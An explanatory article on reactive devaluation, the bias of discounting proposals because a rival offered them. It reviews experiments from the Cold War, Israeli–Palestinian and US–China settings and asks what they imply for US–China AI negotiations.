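# Reactive devaluation and distrust of rival proposals in US–China AI negotiations

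## What reactive devaluation is, and when discounting a rival's offer is reasonable

Reactive devaluation is the tendency to rate a proposal lower because an adversary offered it. Psychologists usually class it as a cognitive bias and study it as one reason negotiations fail even when a deal would have left both sides better off. For instance, a union might dislike a wage formula from management that it would have welcomed from a mediator.

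The United States and China have each proposed ways to govern artificial intelligence (AI), and each regards the other as its chief rival in the field. When either government receives the other's proposal coolly, that may be partly because of who made it, or the proposal may simply be bad. Even when its merits are unclear, a rival's support for it is a reason for some caution.

### Origins, and a place among the barriers

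Lee Ross (1942–2021) and Constance Stillinger introduced the idea of reactive devaluation in a 1988 working paper and developed it in a 1991 article for *Negotiation Journal*. Stillinger wrote her doctoral dissertation at Stanford University on barriers to conflict resolution. Ross, a social psychologist there, was already known for his work on the "fundamental attribution error", the habit of explaining other people's conduct by their character when their circumstances would explain it better. Ross (1995) devoted a chapter, *Reactive Devaluation in Negotiation and Conflict Resolution*, to the effect in *Barriers to Conflict Resolution*, which he edited with the economists Kenneth Arrow and Robert Wilson, the psychologist Amos Tversky and the legal scholar Robert Mnookin. Bland and Ross (2008), in *Relational Barriers*, recall that the contributors were thinking a lot about the Cold War,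 in which two powers were spending vast sums on an arms race that both would have gained from winding down.

In this literature, a barrier is whatever keeps two parties from an agreement that both would prefer to the status quo. In their introduction to the volume, Mnookin and Ross sorted barriers into three kinds. Strategic barriers come from self-interested bargaining, in which each side bluffs, hides its priorities and stalls to get a larger share, and so shrinks the total available to both. Structural or situational barriers lie in institutions, such as negotiators whose interests differ from those of the people they represent, bureaucracies that discourage political risk, or the need for one side to concede first without knowing whether the other will follow. Psychological barriers come from the way ordinary people perceive and interpret events, and Ross included reactive devaluation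 here, along with loss aversion and overconfidence. Robert Mnookin (1993), in *Why Negotiations Fail*, had earlier divided barriers into strategic, principal–agent and cognitive ones, with reactive devaluation as a fourth category. Reactive devaluation arguably belongs in its own category because, unlike overconfidence, it requires a counterpart.

Outside observers need to distinguish reactive devaluation, in which an offer looks worse to the people judging it because a rival made it, from other reasons a government might dismiss the offer. The government may privately like the offer but be holding out for more, or its officials may fear a domestic backlash if they accept. There may also be no deal that both sides would accept. If at least one side prefers no agreement to any agreement on the table, the parties are deadlocked, and having someone else propose the same terms would not help.

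Bland and Ross describe the effect a little more broadly than the definition above. They say compromises lose value when someone offers them, especially when that someone is an adversary. The effect of being offered and the effect of coming from an adversary need different tests. To test the effect of the source, researchers use an attribution experiment, in which everyone judges the same proposal but is randomly told that one party or another wrote it. Ross, Stillinger and their colleagues did this with an arms-reduction plan, and later researchers did it with Israeli and Palestinian peace proposals. To isolate the effect of being offered, researchers compare opinions of a proposal before and after someone makes it, as the Stanford group did when the university was deciding how to divest from apartheid South Africa.

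### Why an offer might lose value

Several mechanisms could produce the discount, and they can work together. Each implies something different about when the discount appears and what would shrink it.

The simplest explanation is source inference, which means using who made an offer as evidence of what the offer is worth. A rival drafts offers with its own interests in mind, so whatever it is willing to sign probably serves it, and what serves it may hurt the other side. The US congressman Floyd Spence made an extreme version of this argument about the strategic arms talks with the Soviet Union. Moscow would accept only a treaty in its own interest, he said, and such a treaty could not be in America's. The last step holds only if every gain for one side is an equal loss for the other, an assumption that negotiation researchers call the fixed pie. Bland and Ross start from the opposite assumption,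 that each party gives up what it values less to get what it values more. If source inference drives the discount, then the discount should be larger when the two sides' interests actually conflict more. It should shrink as readers learn more about the terms, and disappear for a reader who can work out all the consequences unaided.

Reactance changes what people want and has little to do with evidence. The psychologist Jack Brehm developed the theory in the 1960s to describe how people resist limits on their freedom to choose. In bargaining, it means wanting a concession less once it is offered and wanting the withheld alternatives more. The timing of an offer should then matter more than who makes it, and the recipient should value the same concession more the week before the offer than the week after. A university administration could provoke reactance in its students about as well as a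 foreign enemy could in a government. The remedy would be to let the recipient choose among several concessions instead of offering only one. However, a drop in a concession's appeal after the offer does not prove reactance, since the recipient may also reason that anything the other side gave up so readily cannot be worth much.

Loss aversion is the tendency to feel a loss more strongly than a gain of the same size. In most settlements, the two sides exchange concessions, and each counts its own concession as a loss and the other's as a gain. If each concession is worth ten units and losses count double, an even swap feels to both sides like a gain of ten and a loss of twenty, so both reject it.

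Whether people see an outcome as a loss depends on what they compare it with. Korobkin and Guthrie (1994), in *Psychological Barriers to Litigation Settlement*, ran nine experiments with nearly 450 participants. In one, participants played a plaintiff whose car another driver had destroyed, and chose between taking $21,000 immediately and going to trial for a roughly even chance of $28,000 or $10,000. Participants who learned that the car was worth $14,000 overwhelmingly chose to settle. Those who learned that it was worth $24,000, more than the settlement, were more inclined to gamble on the trial. But loss aversion does not fully explain reactive devaluation. It should make people dislike an exchange of concessions no matter who drafted it, so it cannot by itself explain why the same exchange looks worse when it is attributed to a rival. It better explains why compromises disappoint in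 general. It also implies that people should hardly discount an offer that asks nothing of them.

Naive realism is the belief that one sees the issue as it is, and that those who disagree must therefore be biased or acting in bad faith. Bland and Ross observe that parties to a conflict expect neutral outsiders to agree with them, and take it as a sign of hostility when the outsiders do not. The parties may even be keen on dialogue, because each side expects the other to become reasonable once somebody explains the real situation to it. If the other side still disagrees, that seems to prove its bad faith, and any offer it makes is suspect because fair-minded people would have offered what was plainly just. According to an account of a talk by Ross in the Association for Psychological Science's *Peace in the Middle East May Be Impossible*, reactive devaluation is the most impenetrable of the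 barriers that naive realism creates. If this is the mechanism, the people most certain of their own objectivity should discount rival offers the most, and further rounds of talks without progress could deepen the suspicion. A mediator's endorsement might not help much, since the parties would suspect the mediator too.

Finally, the author's name may change what readers take the words to mean. Diplomatic texts are full of phrases that are open to interpretation; Bland and Ross mention "land for peace" and "respect for territorial integrity". They found that moderate Israelis and Palestinians could both endorse East Jerusalem as the capital of a Palestinian state, but that their differences reappeared once they discussed how Palestinians from the West Bank would reach the Haram al-Sharif, the holy site in the Old City, without reducing Israelis' security. Readers have to interpret such phrases,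 and an obvious way to do so is to ask what the author probably wants. Two people who see different names on the same text may therefore understand it as two different proposals. Maoz, Ward and colleagues (2002) examined this possibility in the last of the three studies in *Reactive Devaluation Of An "Israeli" Vs. "Palestinian" Peace Proposal*. If they do understand it differently, readers who see different names should also give different answers when asked what the text requires, and definitions in the text should narrow the gap.

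### How much of the discount is reasonable

Ross himself granted the main objection to calling all this a bias. When a proposal's value is uncertain, an adversary's support for it is evidence about that value, so some discount is rational. Only discounting more than the evidence justifies is a bias.

Some invented numbers, purely for illustration, make the boundary easier to see. Suppose that, before anyone knows who wrote it, a proposal has a probability of 0.5 of being good for the home side. If it is good, the rival would table it with probability 0.3; if it is bad, with probability 0.6. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the chance that a proposal from the rival is good:

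(0.5 × 0.3) / (0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.33

The home side's negotiators would offer a good proposal with probability 0.8 and a bad one with probability 0.2, so the same formula gives 0.80. An unprejudiced reader would therefore rate the same text 47 percentage points lower if it were attributed to the rival.

On these numbers, an attribution experiment that found a gap of that size would not have found any bias. To establish bias, a researcher would need to know how often the rival makes good and bad proposals, and nobody has a reliable count for two governments. The figure of 0.3 is also debatable. It should be higher for a rival that wants a deal, which has to propose something the other side can accept, than for one that is trying to impress third countries.

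Only part of the 47-point gap is devaluation. If a neutral author is equally likely to table good and bad proposals, the name carries no information and the reader's estimate stays at 0.50. Compared with that baseline, the rival's name lowers the estimate by 17 points and the home side's name raises it by 30. An experiment that compares only friend and enemy cannot separate suspicion of the enemy from generosity towards the friend, so a third, neutral author is a valuable addition.

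Bias can enter this calculation in at least two ways. A reader may count the rival's authorship twice, first by interpreting the terms as hostile because the rival wrote them, and then by lowering the estimate again for the same reason. In the example, this lowers the estimate from 0.33 to 0.20, an error of 13 percentage points. Or the reader may start with an unfairly negative view of the rival. Someone who thinks the rival would table a good proposal with probability 0.1, when the true figure is 0.3, will arrive at 0.14 even if their arithmetic is correct. Naive realism would bias the estimate in this second way, by distorting the inputs. Reactance has no place in the calculation, so any reduction it causes is bias.

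If the reader then sees detailed terms that are nine times as likely to appear in a good proposal as in a bad one, the estimates rise to 0.82 for the rival's text and 0.97 for the home side's, and the gap falls from 47 points to about 15. Details that are nine times as likely to appear in a bad proposal as in a good one also narrow the gap, but by less.

| What the reader knows | Rival's name | Neutral author | Own side's name | Gap between rival and own side |
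|---|---|---|---|---|
| The author only; terms are vague | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 47 points |
| Detailed terms that favour the home side | 0.82 | 0.90 | 0.97 | about 15 points |
| Detailed terms that count against it | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.31 | about 26 points |

The reason is easier to follow in odds. Based on the name alone, the odds that the proposal is good are 1 to 2 if it comes from the rival and 4 to 1 if it comes from the home side. The favourable details multiply both by nine, to 4.5 to 1 and 36 to 1. The home side's odds are still eight times the rival's, but the name now makes less difference to the probability because the details have made the proposal likely to be good whichever side wrote it.

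This assumes that details are equally good evidence whoever wrote them. A wary official might dispute that, because a clever adversary can draft attractive-looking terms that contain a trap. If favourable details from the rival are only three times as likely in a good proposal as in a bad one, the probability that its proposal is good rises to 0.60 instead of 0.82, and the gap stays at 37 points. Detail helps most when the home side can check it without relying on the rival's word.

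A rival's name should therefore lower the perceived value of vague offers most, and a good part of that discount is reasonable. A discount that stays large when the terms are precise and easy to check is much harder to defend. Researchers have reported devaluation of offers with little ambiguity, and of offers from people whom the recipients did not regard as opponents. Source inference does not readily explain either result, so some bias probably exists alongside the reasonable caution. This leaves negotiators with an uncomfortable trade-off. Vague language often makes agreement possible, because each side can sign while keeping its own interpretation, and Bland and Ross accept that putting off a hard question can be useful if it is likely to matter less later. But adversaries tend to fill the gaps with suspicions about the author, and they have most reason to discount a statement of general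 principles, which a government can issue easily.

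## Experiments on offers from adversaries

In one of the first experiments on reactive devaluation, near the end of the Cold War, Stillinger, Ross and their colleagues stopped pedestrians in the United States and described a plan for drastic cuts to both superpowers' nuclear arsenals. They varied only who they said had proposed it. When they credited the plan to President Ronald Reagan, 90 percent of people called it favourable to the United States or even-handed, compared with 80 percent when they credited it to unnamed policy analysts and 44 percent when they credited it to the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev.

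The analysts provide a useful baseline because they are close to a neutral author. Compared with attributing the plan to them, attributing it to Gorbachev lowered support by 36 points and attributing it to Reagan raised it by 10, so most of the gap came from suspicion of the enemy rather than loyalty to the president. The 10-point difference may be due to chance. It would need about a hundred people per version to be statistically significant, whereas the 36-point difference would need only twenty. The pedestrians probably assumed the analysts were American, though, which would make the baseline slightly too favorable.

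The experiment can't settle whether the pedestrians were biased. The name caused the difference, since the plan was otherwise the same, but Gorbachev's name was also evidence about the plan. As a crude approximation, treat the share of people who approved as one pedestrian's probability that the plan was fair to the United States. He would give the analysts' plan an 80 percent chance of being fair and Gorbachev's 44 percent. To justify the drop, he would have to think that Gorbachev was about five times as likely to propose such a plan if it was bad for America as if it was fair. Many Americans in the 1980s would have believed something like that, and nobody knows the true ratio.

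### Testing whether the offer itself does the damage

The arms study also can't test for reactance, the tendency to dislike whatever one is offered. The plan was presented as already proposed under all three names, so reactance should lower all three ratings and largely cancel out when they are compared.

The same researchers took the opposite approach during the controversy over Stanford's South African assets. They asked students to rate possible divestment plans before and after the university announced its decision. Students rated the plans, including the one the university eventually adopted, more highly while they were hypothetical. The university was the source throughout, so a change of author can't explain the fall. Instead, a possibility had become an actual offer, which is the change that matters for reactance.

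Time also passed, the campus argument continued, and the students learned which plan the administration was willing to accept. They might reasonably have concluded that this plan required the least of the administration. The divestment study therefore found the drop that reactance predicts but did not rule out inference as the cause. A stricter test would tell randomly chosen people that a concession has been offered and tell the others, in the same week, that it has not.

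*Affirming The Self To Promote Agreement With Another* (Ward, Atkins and colleagues, 2011) describes a laboratory experiment in which participants played a student negotiating with a professor for greater rewards for work on a joint project. Participants tended to think less of a concession the professor offered than of one the professor had not offered. This tendency shrank significantly when they first focused on a personal value that mattered to them, an exercise psychologists call self-affirmation. A second experiment repeated the result and ruled out several explanations for it, including that affirmed participants were in a better mood, were distracted, or had come to think better of the professor's motives.

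The self-affirmation experiment is some of the better evidence that part of the discount is bias. Thinking about one's own values gives no information about what a professor's concession is worth, so participants who were only weighing evidence should not have changed their ratings. Affirmation may, however, make people less careful in general and remove some reasonable caution along with the bias. A professor is also hardly an enemy, so the experiment is better evidence about the effect of being offered something than about the effect of who offers it.

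Another way to limit inference is to make the value of the offer obvious. *Does Competition Really Bring Out the Worst?* describes an experiment in which men received fair and unfair offers of money from members of their own group and of three rival groups. The more distant and hostile the proposer's group was, the more offers they rejected. In the competitive setting, they rejected many more of the fairer offers from rivals and accepted more unfair ones from their own side. A sum of money is worth the same whoever offers it, so the men can't have been inferring a hidden catch. But they may have given up money to keep it from a rival out of spite, which doesn't require misjudging the offer's value.

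### Israeli and Palestinian plans under each other's names

Maoz and colleagues ran the attribution experiment in an ongoing conflict, using real diplomatic texts. In their first study, Israeli Jews read a peace plan that the Israeli side had actually written. Participants rated it lower when told it came from the Palestinians than when told it came from the Israeli government.

The participants' lower ratings of their own side's plan do not prove bias, because the researchers had given them a false label, and a perfectly rational reader who believed it would also misjudge the plan. Stronger evidence comes from the work of Maoz and colleagues, which, according to *Preferring balanced vs advantageous peace agreements* (2010), indicates that the effect can survive a detailed description of the proposal, which counts against a purely rational explanation.

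The second study used a Palestinian plan and recruited both Israeli Jews and Israeli Arabs. Both groups rated the plan lower when the researchers attributed it to the other side.

The researchers also divided the Jewish participants into "hawks" and "doves", roughly those who opposed and those who favoured concessions for peace. Israel had a dovish government at the time. When the plan was attributed to that government, the hawks, unlike the doves, thought it relatively bad for Jews and good for Arabs. The hawks reacted to their own elected government much as people react to an adversary, which suggests that the line between friend and enemy doesn't always follow a national border.

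Arab participants drew the opposite conclusion from the same label and thought the government's plan was relatively bad for Arabs and good for Jews. Both groups had grounds for suspicion, since the dovish government wanted things that hawks did not, and to the Arabs it was still an Israeli government. But at least one group probably misjudged who stood to gain, unless the two were judging the plan by different standards. The comparison doesn't show which group was wrong or how much of the error the label caused.

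In the third study, Maoz and colleagues explored how far different readings of the terms help explain the lower ratings. Suppose a reader takes "security cooperation" to mean joint patrols if Israel wrote the plan and very little if the Palestinians did. It may then be sensible for the reader to rate the plan differently depending on who wrote it, and any mistake would lie in the interpretation.

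### Mediators, and news of what the other side thinks

If people value a proposal less because an adversary made it, an obvious remedy is to have someone else make it. Maoz (1999), in *The impact of third-party communications on the Israeli-Palestinian negotiations*, tested this using Israeli press reports of an appeal for Israel to make concessions. Israeli Jews responded more favourably to the same appeal when it came from an American source than when it came from a Palestinian one, and the size of the difference depended on whether they were hawks or doves. However, the United States is Israel's closest ally, so the experiment doesn't show that a neutral mediator would do as well. It also can't separate bias from inference, because Israelis had good reason to think that Washington cared more about their security than the Palestinians did.

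People may judge a proposal by the other side's reaction to it as well as by who made it. In *The effect of news coverage concerning the opponents' reaction to a concession*, Maoz (2006) gave Israeli Jews a news report about a concession that Israel had proposed. Some read that the Palestinians had accepted it, and others that the Palestinians had rejected it. Those who read about a rejection thought better of the concession, a pattern Maoz calls "reactive reevaluation". The reported reaction affected doves but not hawks.

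This too has a sensible explanation. If the Palestinians turned down a concession, perhaps Israel was not giving much away. It is also easy to approve of a concession that will now never happen. Still, the result is awkward for negotiators, because the public on the offering side starts to like a deal less just when it becomes possible.

Readers who believe in a fixed pie should react this way. Such beliefs are common in studies of negotiators and can persist after the talks are over. Maoz and McCauley's *Psychological correlates of support for compromise* found that, in a national sample of 550 Israeli Jews, people who saw the conflict as zero-sum were more likely to oppose the compromises Israelis were discussing in 2002. The causation could run either way, since people who already dislike a compromise may then decide that whatever helps the Palestinians must hurt Israel.

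*Preferring balanced vs advantageous peace agreements* reports a direct test that found little support for fixed-pie thinking. In spring 2006, interviewers telephoned 450 Israelis about the Geneva Accords, a peace agreement negotiated by unofficial Israeli and Palestinian delegations. They asked each person to imagine poll results in which most Israelis supported the accords, most opposed them, or no information about Israeli opinion was given, with the same three possibilities for Palestinians. The researchers randomly assigned each person one of the nine combinations.

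When people imagined that most Israelis supported the accords, 57 percent said they would vote for them, compared with 39 percent when they imagined that most Israelis opposed them. Palestinian opinion had no detectable effect of its own on how people said they would vote, or on whether they thought the accords were good for Israel.

Votes seemed to depend on whether the two publics agreed. When the imagined polls matched, 55 percent of participants would have voted for the accords, compared with 46 percent when they did not, a difference just short of statistical significance. Even when both publics were opposed, 52 percent would have voted in favour. The researchers argue that people care whether a deal can be carried out, and doubt that a side which feels cheated will keep its word. Participants rated the accords as significantly more likely to succeed when the two publics agreed, and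 this belief accounted for the effect on their votes.

Even if participants hardly believed the imagined polls, that can't fully explain the result. Those told of majority support among Palestinians rated their agreement that most Palestinians supported the accords at 3.5 out of 7, against 3.0 among those told of majority opposition. The Israeli polls moved beliefs by the same half a point (3.2 against 2.7), yet they moved the vote by 18 percentage points. A bigger limitation is that the researchers varied who liked the agreement but not who wrote it. They also didn't describe its contents to participants in detail. The result is a problem for a simple fixed-pie account, but it doesn't contradict the attribution experiments.

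It may not contradict Maoz either. When one side makes a concession, its supporters may take the other side's pleasure as a sign that it gave too much. But an agreement lasts only if both sides keep to it, so the other side's pleasure is partly good news. If that is right, presenting a proposal as something both sides must carry out should reduce the discount. Caring about implementation is reasonable, so a smaller discount would not by itself mean that people had become less biased.

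### The language of the offer, and the replication record

The most detailed recent numbers come from *Lingua Franca as a Hidden Barrier to Conflict Resolution* (Grant and colleagues, 2022), which mainly examines whether it matters that adversaries often negotiate in a language native to neither of them. In the first study, 307 Jewish Israelis read a five-point proposal on security cooperation and rated how good it was for Israel from 1 to 9. The researchers randomly varied whether the proposal was in Hebrew or English, and whether it came from the Israeli or the Palestinian delegation.

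| Language | Palestinian delegation | Israeli delegation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hebrew | 5.57 | 6.32 | 0.75 |
| English | 4.55 | 5.19 | 0.64 |

Across both languages, the Palestinian version averaged 5.09 and the Israeli version 5.78. The effect is modest, at about a third of a standard deviation. If we picked one reader of each version at random, the reader of the Israeli version would give the higher rating only about 60 percent of the time. The attribution had a larger effect on how good people thought the proposal was for the Palestinians. That rating averaged 6.74 when the proposal was attributed to the Palestinians and 5.59 when it was attributed to the Israelis.

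Language affected participants' ratings of how good a proposal was for Israel more than authorship did. Participants even preferred a Palestinian proposal in Hebrew to an Israeli one in English. But Hebrew raised the ratings of both sides' proposals by about a point and left the gap between them almost unchanged. Using the recipient's language therefore seems to make any offer more welcome, but there is no sign that it reduces reactive devaluation.

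Grant and colleagues found the same language effect in two more studies, a preregistered one (with its plan filed in advance) of 411 people and a third study of 404. The differences were smaller, at 0.49 and 0.65 points, and every proposal in these two studies came from the Palestinians. In the third study, readers of the English version reported more hatred and less sympathy. Source inference does not easily explain the second study, in which readers of the English version thought the Palestinian delegation was acting less in its own interest but still rated its proposal lower. All three samples were more left-wing, secular and educated than Jewish Israelis in general.

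The first of these studies is the closest to a modern replication of reactive devaluation. As is usual, it compares friend and enemy without a neutral author, and it can't separate bias from inference any better than the arms study could. Its effect is only about a quarter the size of the gap between Reagan and Gorbachev in the arms study, which would be roughly 1.4 standard deviations if opinions followed a bell curve. The comparison is rough because the questions, countries and decades all differ, but anyone who quotes the arms study's 90 and 44 percent as the typical size of the effect is probably exaggerating it.

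There are few replications of reactive devaluation. As of late 2026, nobody appears to have published a meta-analysis of the effect or a preregistered replication of the arms or divestment studies. Published failures to replicate are also hard to find, but this is only weak evidence that the effect is reliable, because null results often go unpublished. Korobkin and Guthrie included reactive devaluation in their litigation experiments as one of three psychological processes that might keep people from settling. They concluded that such processes can affect the decision to settle, but they drew this conclusion about the three as a group.

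A small group of researchers produced much of the remaining evidence. Ross worked on the arms, divestment and professor studies and, with Maoz, on the 2002 paper. Maoz then wrote or co-wrote most of the other Israeli work. The differences between hawks and doves are also inconsistent. Hawks devalued the dovish government's plan in 2002 while doves did not, but in 2006 only doves responded to the news of a rejection. In the 2022 study, political views did not change the effect of the source. The experiments may have given people different ideas of who the opponent was, or some of these differences may be noise. Larger samples, a neutral author, and asking participants beforehand how often they expect the other side to make a fair offer would help distinguish these explanations.

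## Whether the effect carries over to groups and governments

Reactive devaluation may matter to governments partly because other common biases also favour hawkish views. In *Hawkish Biases*, Kahneman and Renshon (2009) listed seven errors of judgment, including overconfidence, loss aversion and reactive devaluation, and argued that they generally favour hawks. They suggested that if a national leader heard conflicting advice from a hawk and a dove, these biases would make the hawk's arguments more persuasive than they deserve to be.

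Some of the seven probably reinforce each other. People tend to explain a rival's hostile acts by its character and its friendly acts by its circumstances. This pattern appeared in interviews with political activists in Egypt, Israel, Jordan, Lebanon and Syria. A government that thinks this way learns little from a generous offer, because it assumes circumstances forced the rival to make it.

Kahneman and Renshon argued that psychological biases favour hawkish views, but found no deep reason why they should. They also accepted that leaders have a duty to be wary of a rival's offers, and that nobody can prove a bias caused a particular decision.

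Most of the experiments tested individuals, while governments decide through cabinets, committees and ministries. Combining individual judgments into a group decision can shrink a bias or enlarge it. Suppose five advisers each estimate what an offer is worth and the group takes the average. Their separate mistakes partly cancel out, but if all five mark the offer down by ten points because of who made it, the average also falls by ten points.

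When members vote independently, a majority vote exaggerates whichever way they already lean. If a rival's name makes each of five members 60 percent likely to reject a good offer, the majority will reject it 68 percent of the time. If each is only 40 percent likely to reject it, the figure is 32 percent. Discussion could shift the result either way, since one member might point out that the terms are good, or the members might make each other more suspicious.

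### A trade proposal from Washington or Beijing

*Hawkish Biases and Group Decision Making* (Kertzer, Holmes and colleagues, 2022) reports three large experiments on how deciding in groups affects such biases. In the experiment on reactive devaluation, run in 2019 and 2020, the researchers showed 3,987 Americans a proposal on trade between the United States and China, and randomly credited it to either the American or the Chinese government.

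Some participants decided alone, and others decided in one of two kinds of group. In hierarchical groups, a leader had the final say after hearing from the others, like a president with advisers. In horizontal groups, members decided together as equals, like a committee.

| Who decided | Change in support when China was the author (0–1 scale) | Standard error | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|---|
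| Individuals | −0.019 | 0.017 | −0.052 to +0.014 |
| Groups with a leader | +0.013 | 0.028 | −0.042 to +0.068 |
| Groups of equals | −0.063 | 0.030 | −0.122 to −0.004 |

Only the groups of equals supported the proposal significantly less when it came from China. This is thin evidence that committees bring out a bias that individuals barely have. With three comparisons, there is about a 14 percent chance that at least one will look significant by luck alone. The result for groups of equals also does not differ significantly from the results for individuals or for groups with a leader.

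The average of the three results, weighted by precision, is a drop of 0.020, with an interval from −0.046 to +0.005. In the 2022 Israeli study of a security proposal, the gap between the Israeli and Palestinian labels was equivalent to 0.086 on this scale. The two studies asked different questions, but any effect of China's name on these Americans was probably at most about half that gap.

Kertzer and colleagues concluded from all three experiments that groups are just as susceptible to these biases as individuals. The finding is weaker for reactive devaluation, because the individuals hardly showed that bias. Still, neither kind of group significantly reduced the biases, and diverse groups were about as biased as homogeneous ones, so there is little reason to expect discussion to remove reactive devaluation where it exists.

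Kertzer and colleagues suggested that the effect was small because the proposal's detailed terms gave participants less need to rely on its author's name, and because the rivalry between the United States and China was relatively mild at the time.

Other research supports the idea that detail matters. *Abstraction and Detail in Experimental Design* (Brutger, Kertzer and colleagues, 2023) repeated a range of survey experiments with different amounts of background information and found that more context weakened the effects. This may be because people reason better when they know more, or because they overlook the name in a longer text. If they overlook it, the small effect is weak evidence about diplomats, who read drafts closely and always know who sent them. Detail is also unlikely to be the whole explanation, because Maoz and colleagues found the effect in their Israeli research even when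 the terms were detailed.

This is the most direct test of reactive devaluation in groups, but it differs greatly from a negotiation over AI. It concerned trade, where the gains and losses are more familiar and neither government has to trust the other's account of what happens in its data centres. No participants took part as officials, and none were Chinese. The experiment also didn't attribute any proposal to a neutral author, so distrust of Washington among Americans who disliked their own government could have hidden some suspicion of Beijing.

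### Whether the rivalry is still mild

If a mild rivalry explains the small effect, the effect should have grown as relations got worse. In summer 2020, 26 percent of Americans called China an enemy rather than a competitor or a partner, according to the Pew Research Center (2026). The share rose to 34 percent in spring 2021 and 42 percent in 2024, then fell to 33 percent in 2025 and 28 percent in January 2026. Repeating the experiment in 2024 would have been a good test of the explanation, but nobody appears to have done so. A repeat now would be less useful because Americans are about as hostile to China as they were in 2020.

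The comparison is imperfect because Pew conducted the 2020 survey by phone and lists it separately from the later ones. Answers can also change quickly, as when the share calling China an enemy fell from 35 to 25 percent between January and spring 2022. In each of these surveys, though, at least half of Americans called China a competitor, a fairly mild term for a rival.

Other surveys have found that Americans' views of China are improving. Pew Research Center's *Americans' views of China have grown somewhat more positive in recent years* (2026) found that 27 percent had a favourable opinion of China, up six points from a year earlier. Kafura (2026), in *As Fears of China Wane, Americans Favor Greater Engagement with Beijing*, reports that more than half of the public supports cooperation and engagement, including a growing number of Republicans. But Clancy (2026), in *Americans' views of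 China have warmed in recent years*, found that Americans' feelings remain mostly cold and differ sharply by party and generation.

Some American voters have warmed to China since 2024, but their views may be a poor guide to those of the negotiators who would respond to a Chinese proposal. The US government and foreign policy experts have focused on competition with China over the past decade, according to Brookings' *How do Americans see China?* (2026).

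Chinese opinion of the United States looks harsher. *Chinese Public Wants a Balanced Approach to the United States*, by Kafura, Smeltz and colleagues, reports that 17 percent of 1,002 Chinese adults surveyed by telephone between April and June 2025 called the United States a friend of China, and 83 percent said it was not. It contrasts this with a 2020 poll by another organisation, in which 39 percent had a favourable view of the United States. The questions differed, and people in China may censor their answers, but opinion there has probably hardened since the trade experiment.

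Hostility also responds to events. The two governments announced a tentative trade deal while the 2025 survey was under way. The share of respondents who called the United States a friend rose from 13 percent before the announcement to 20 percent after it, and support for a policy of friendly cooperation rose from 18 to 28 percent. If hostility drives the discount, a deal in one area might make the next offer look better, at least for a while.

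The mild-rivalry explanation implies that Chinese participants would devalue an American proposal more than Americans devalued a Chinese one. Nobody seems to have tested this, but Kertzer, Brutger and Quek (2024) ran a related experiment with both publics in *Perspective Taking and the Security Dilemma*. They looked for the thinking behind a spiral in which each country sees the other's defensive arming as a threat, and found it in both countries, more so among Chinese participants. Asking people to take the other side's perspective often made them favour escalation, which suggests that empathy may not make a rival's offers more welcome.

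### Officials compared with the public

Diplomats and ministers might be less prone to bias than the public because they know more and have more practice. *Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior* (Kertzer, 2022) covers 162 comparisons in which researchers gave the same experimental treatment to ordinary people and to political elites, including current and former politicians, civil servants and military officers. After a correction for the large number of tests, the two groups responded significantly differently in only 19 comparisons, or 12 percent.

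Guntermann and Lenz (2022), in *Replication of "Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior" by Joshua Kertzer*, found that this result survived many checks. But they questioned how informative it is, because a treatment that affects neither elites nor the public will make the two groups look alike even if they think very differently. They set aside 23 treatments that were placebos, not political or otherwise unsuitable. Of the remaining 139, only 28 significantly affected the public and only 30 the elites.

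Elites and the public responded significantly differently to 43 percent of the treatments that affected the public and 63 percent of those that affected elites. These percentages probably overstate the true difference because many of the elite samples were small. In a small sample, an effect usually has to come out unusually large to count as significant, and an unusually large effect in one group is likely to differ from the effect in the other.

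Another of Guntermann and Lenz's checks is more relevant to reactive devaluation. When they left out treatments that tested well-established psychological biases, the share of significant differences between elites and the public rose from 23 to 30 percent, so the two groups seem to differ less on those biases than on other matters. If officials resemble the public in this respect, the trade experiment is some evidence about them too, and it suggests a small effect when the terms are detailed.

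Experience does not reliably protect people from bias. Kahneman and Renshon mention that experienced traders of sports memorabilia were less likely to overvalue things they owned, but that professional financial analysts were as overconfident as students. Traders soon learn whether a price was wrong. Diplomats may be more like the analysts, because they rarely find out what would have happened if their government had accepted an offer they turned down.

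Leaders' attitudes may matter more than their experience when they judge another country's signals. *Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes* (Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon, 2018) reports an experiment with decision-makers from the Israeli parliament. How credible they found another country's signals of resolve depended on their outlook on foreign policy, while their military or political experience made little difference.

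A government's response to a rival may therefore depend heavily on which advisers take part in the decision. In *Advisers and Aggregation in Foreign Policy Decision-Making*, Jost, Kertzer and colleagues (2024) studied 2,685 deliberations between US presidents and their advisers from 1947 to 1988 and estimated how hawkish each of the 1,134 participants was. The more hawks dominated a discussion, the more likely presidents were to choose conflict, even after allowing for the president's own views. Presidents might call in more hawks when a situation is already dangerous, which would explain some of the pattern, but the result still suggests that individual leanings do not simply cancel out when a group makes a decision.

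Groups can also be slow to change their minds. In an experiment reported in *Diplomacy by Committee* (Wayne, Mukaigawara, Kertzer and colleagues, 2025), groups started with a higher estimate of an adversary's resolve than individuals did and revised it less when they received new information. If groups treat offers the same way, a ministry that dismisses a rival's first proposal as propaganda may be slow to notice when a later one is better.

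### When interest looks like bias

When talks are deadlocked because one government does not want a deal, its refusals can look just like reactive devaluation to outsiders. The 1955 disarmament talks are a good example.

In May that year, the Soviet Union accepted much of a disarmament plan that Britain and France had drafted and the United States had supported, including limits on the size of armies. Western delegates at first welcomed the change. But by September the United States had placed a reservation on all the positions it had taken before that summer's Geneva summit, and no longer stood by terms it had supported while the Soviet Union was rejecting them.

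Declassified papers suggest that the United States had not wanted a deal in the first place, although the terms seemed to have lost their appeal because an adversary now wanted them. The United States was ahead in nuclear weapons and had reason to keep its lead. A government in that position can support generous terms in public while it expects the other side to refuse. If the other side accepts, the government has to find fault with its own proposal.

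There were also honest objections, since inspectors had no reliable way to find hidden stocks of nuclear material, as the Soviets acknowledged in their proposal. Bias may also have entered earlier, if American officials preferred no deal because they overestimated how likely the Soviet Union was to cheat. But putting another country's name on the plan would not have solved the problem, because the plan was originally British and French.

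In the Strategic Arms Reduction Talks (START), which began in 1982, the United States and the Soviet Union eventually reached an agreement, but each had its own idea of a fair one. The United States based its case on "strategic stability", the principle that neither side should have a reason to strike first in a crisis. It argued that land-based missiles with several warheads were the most dangerous weapons, because each could destroy several enemy missiles and was itself a tempting target.

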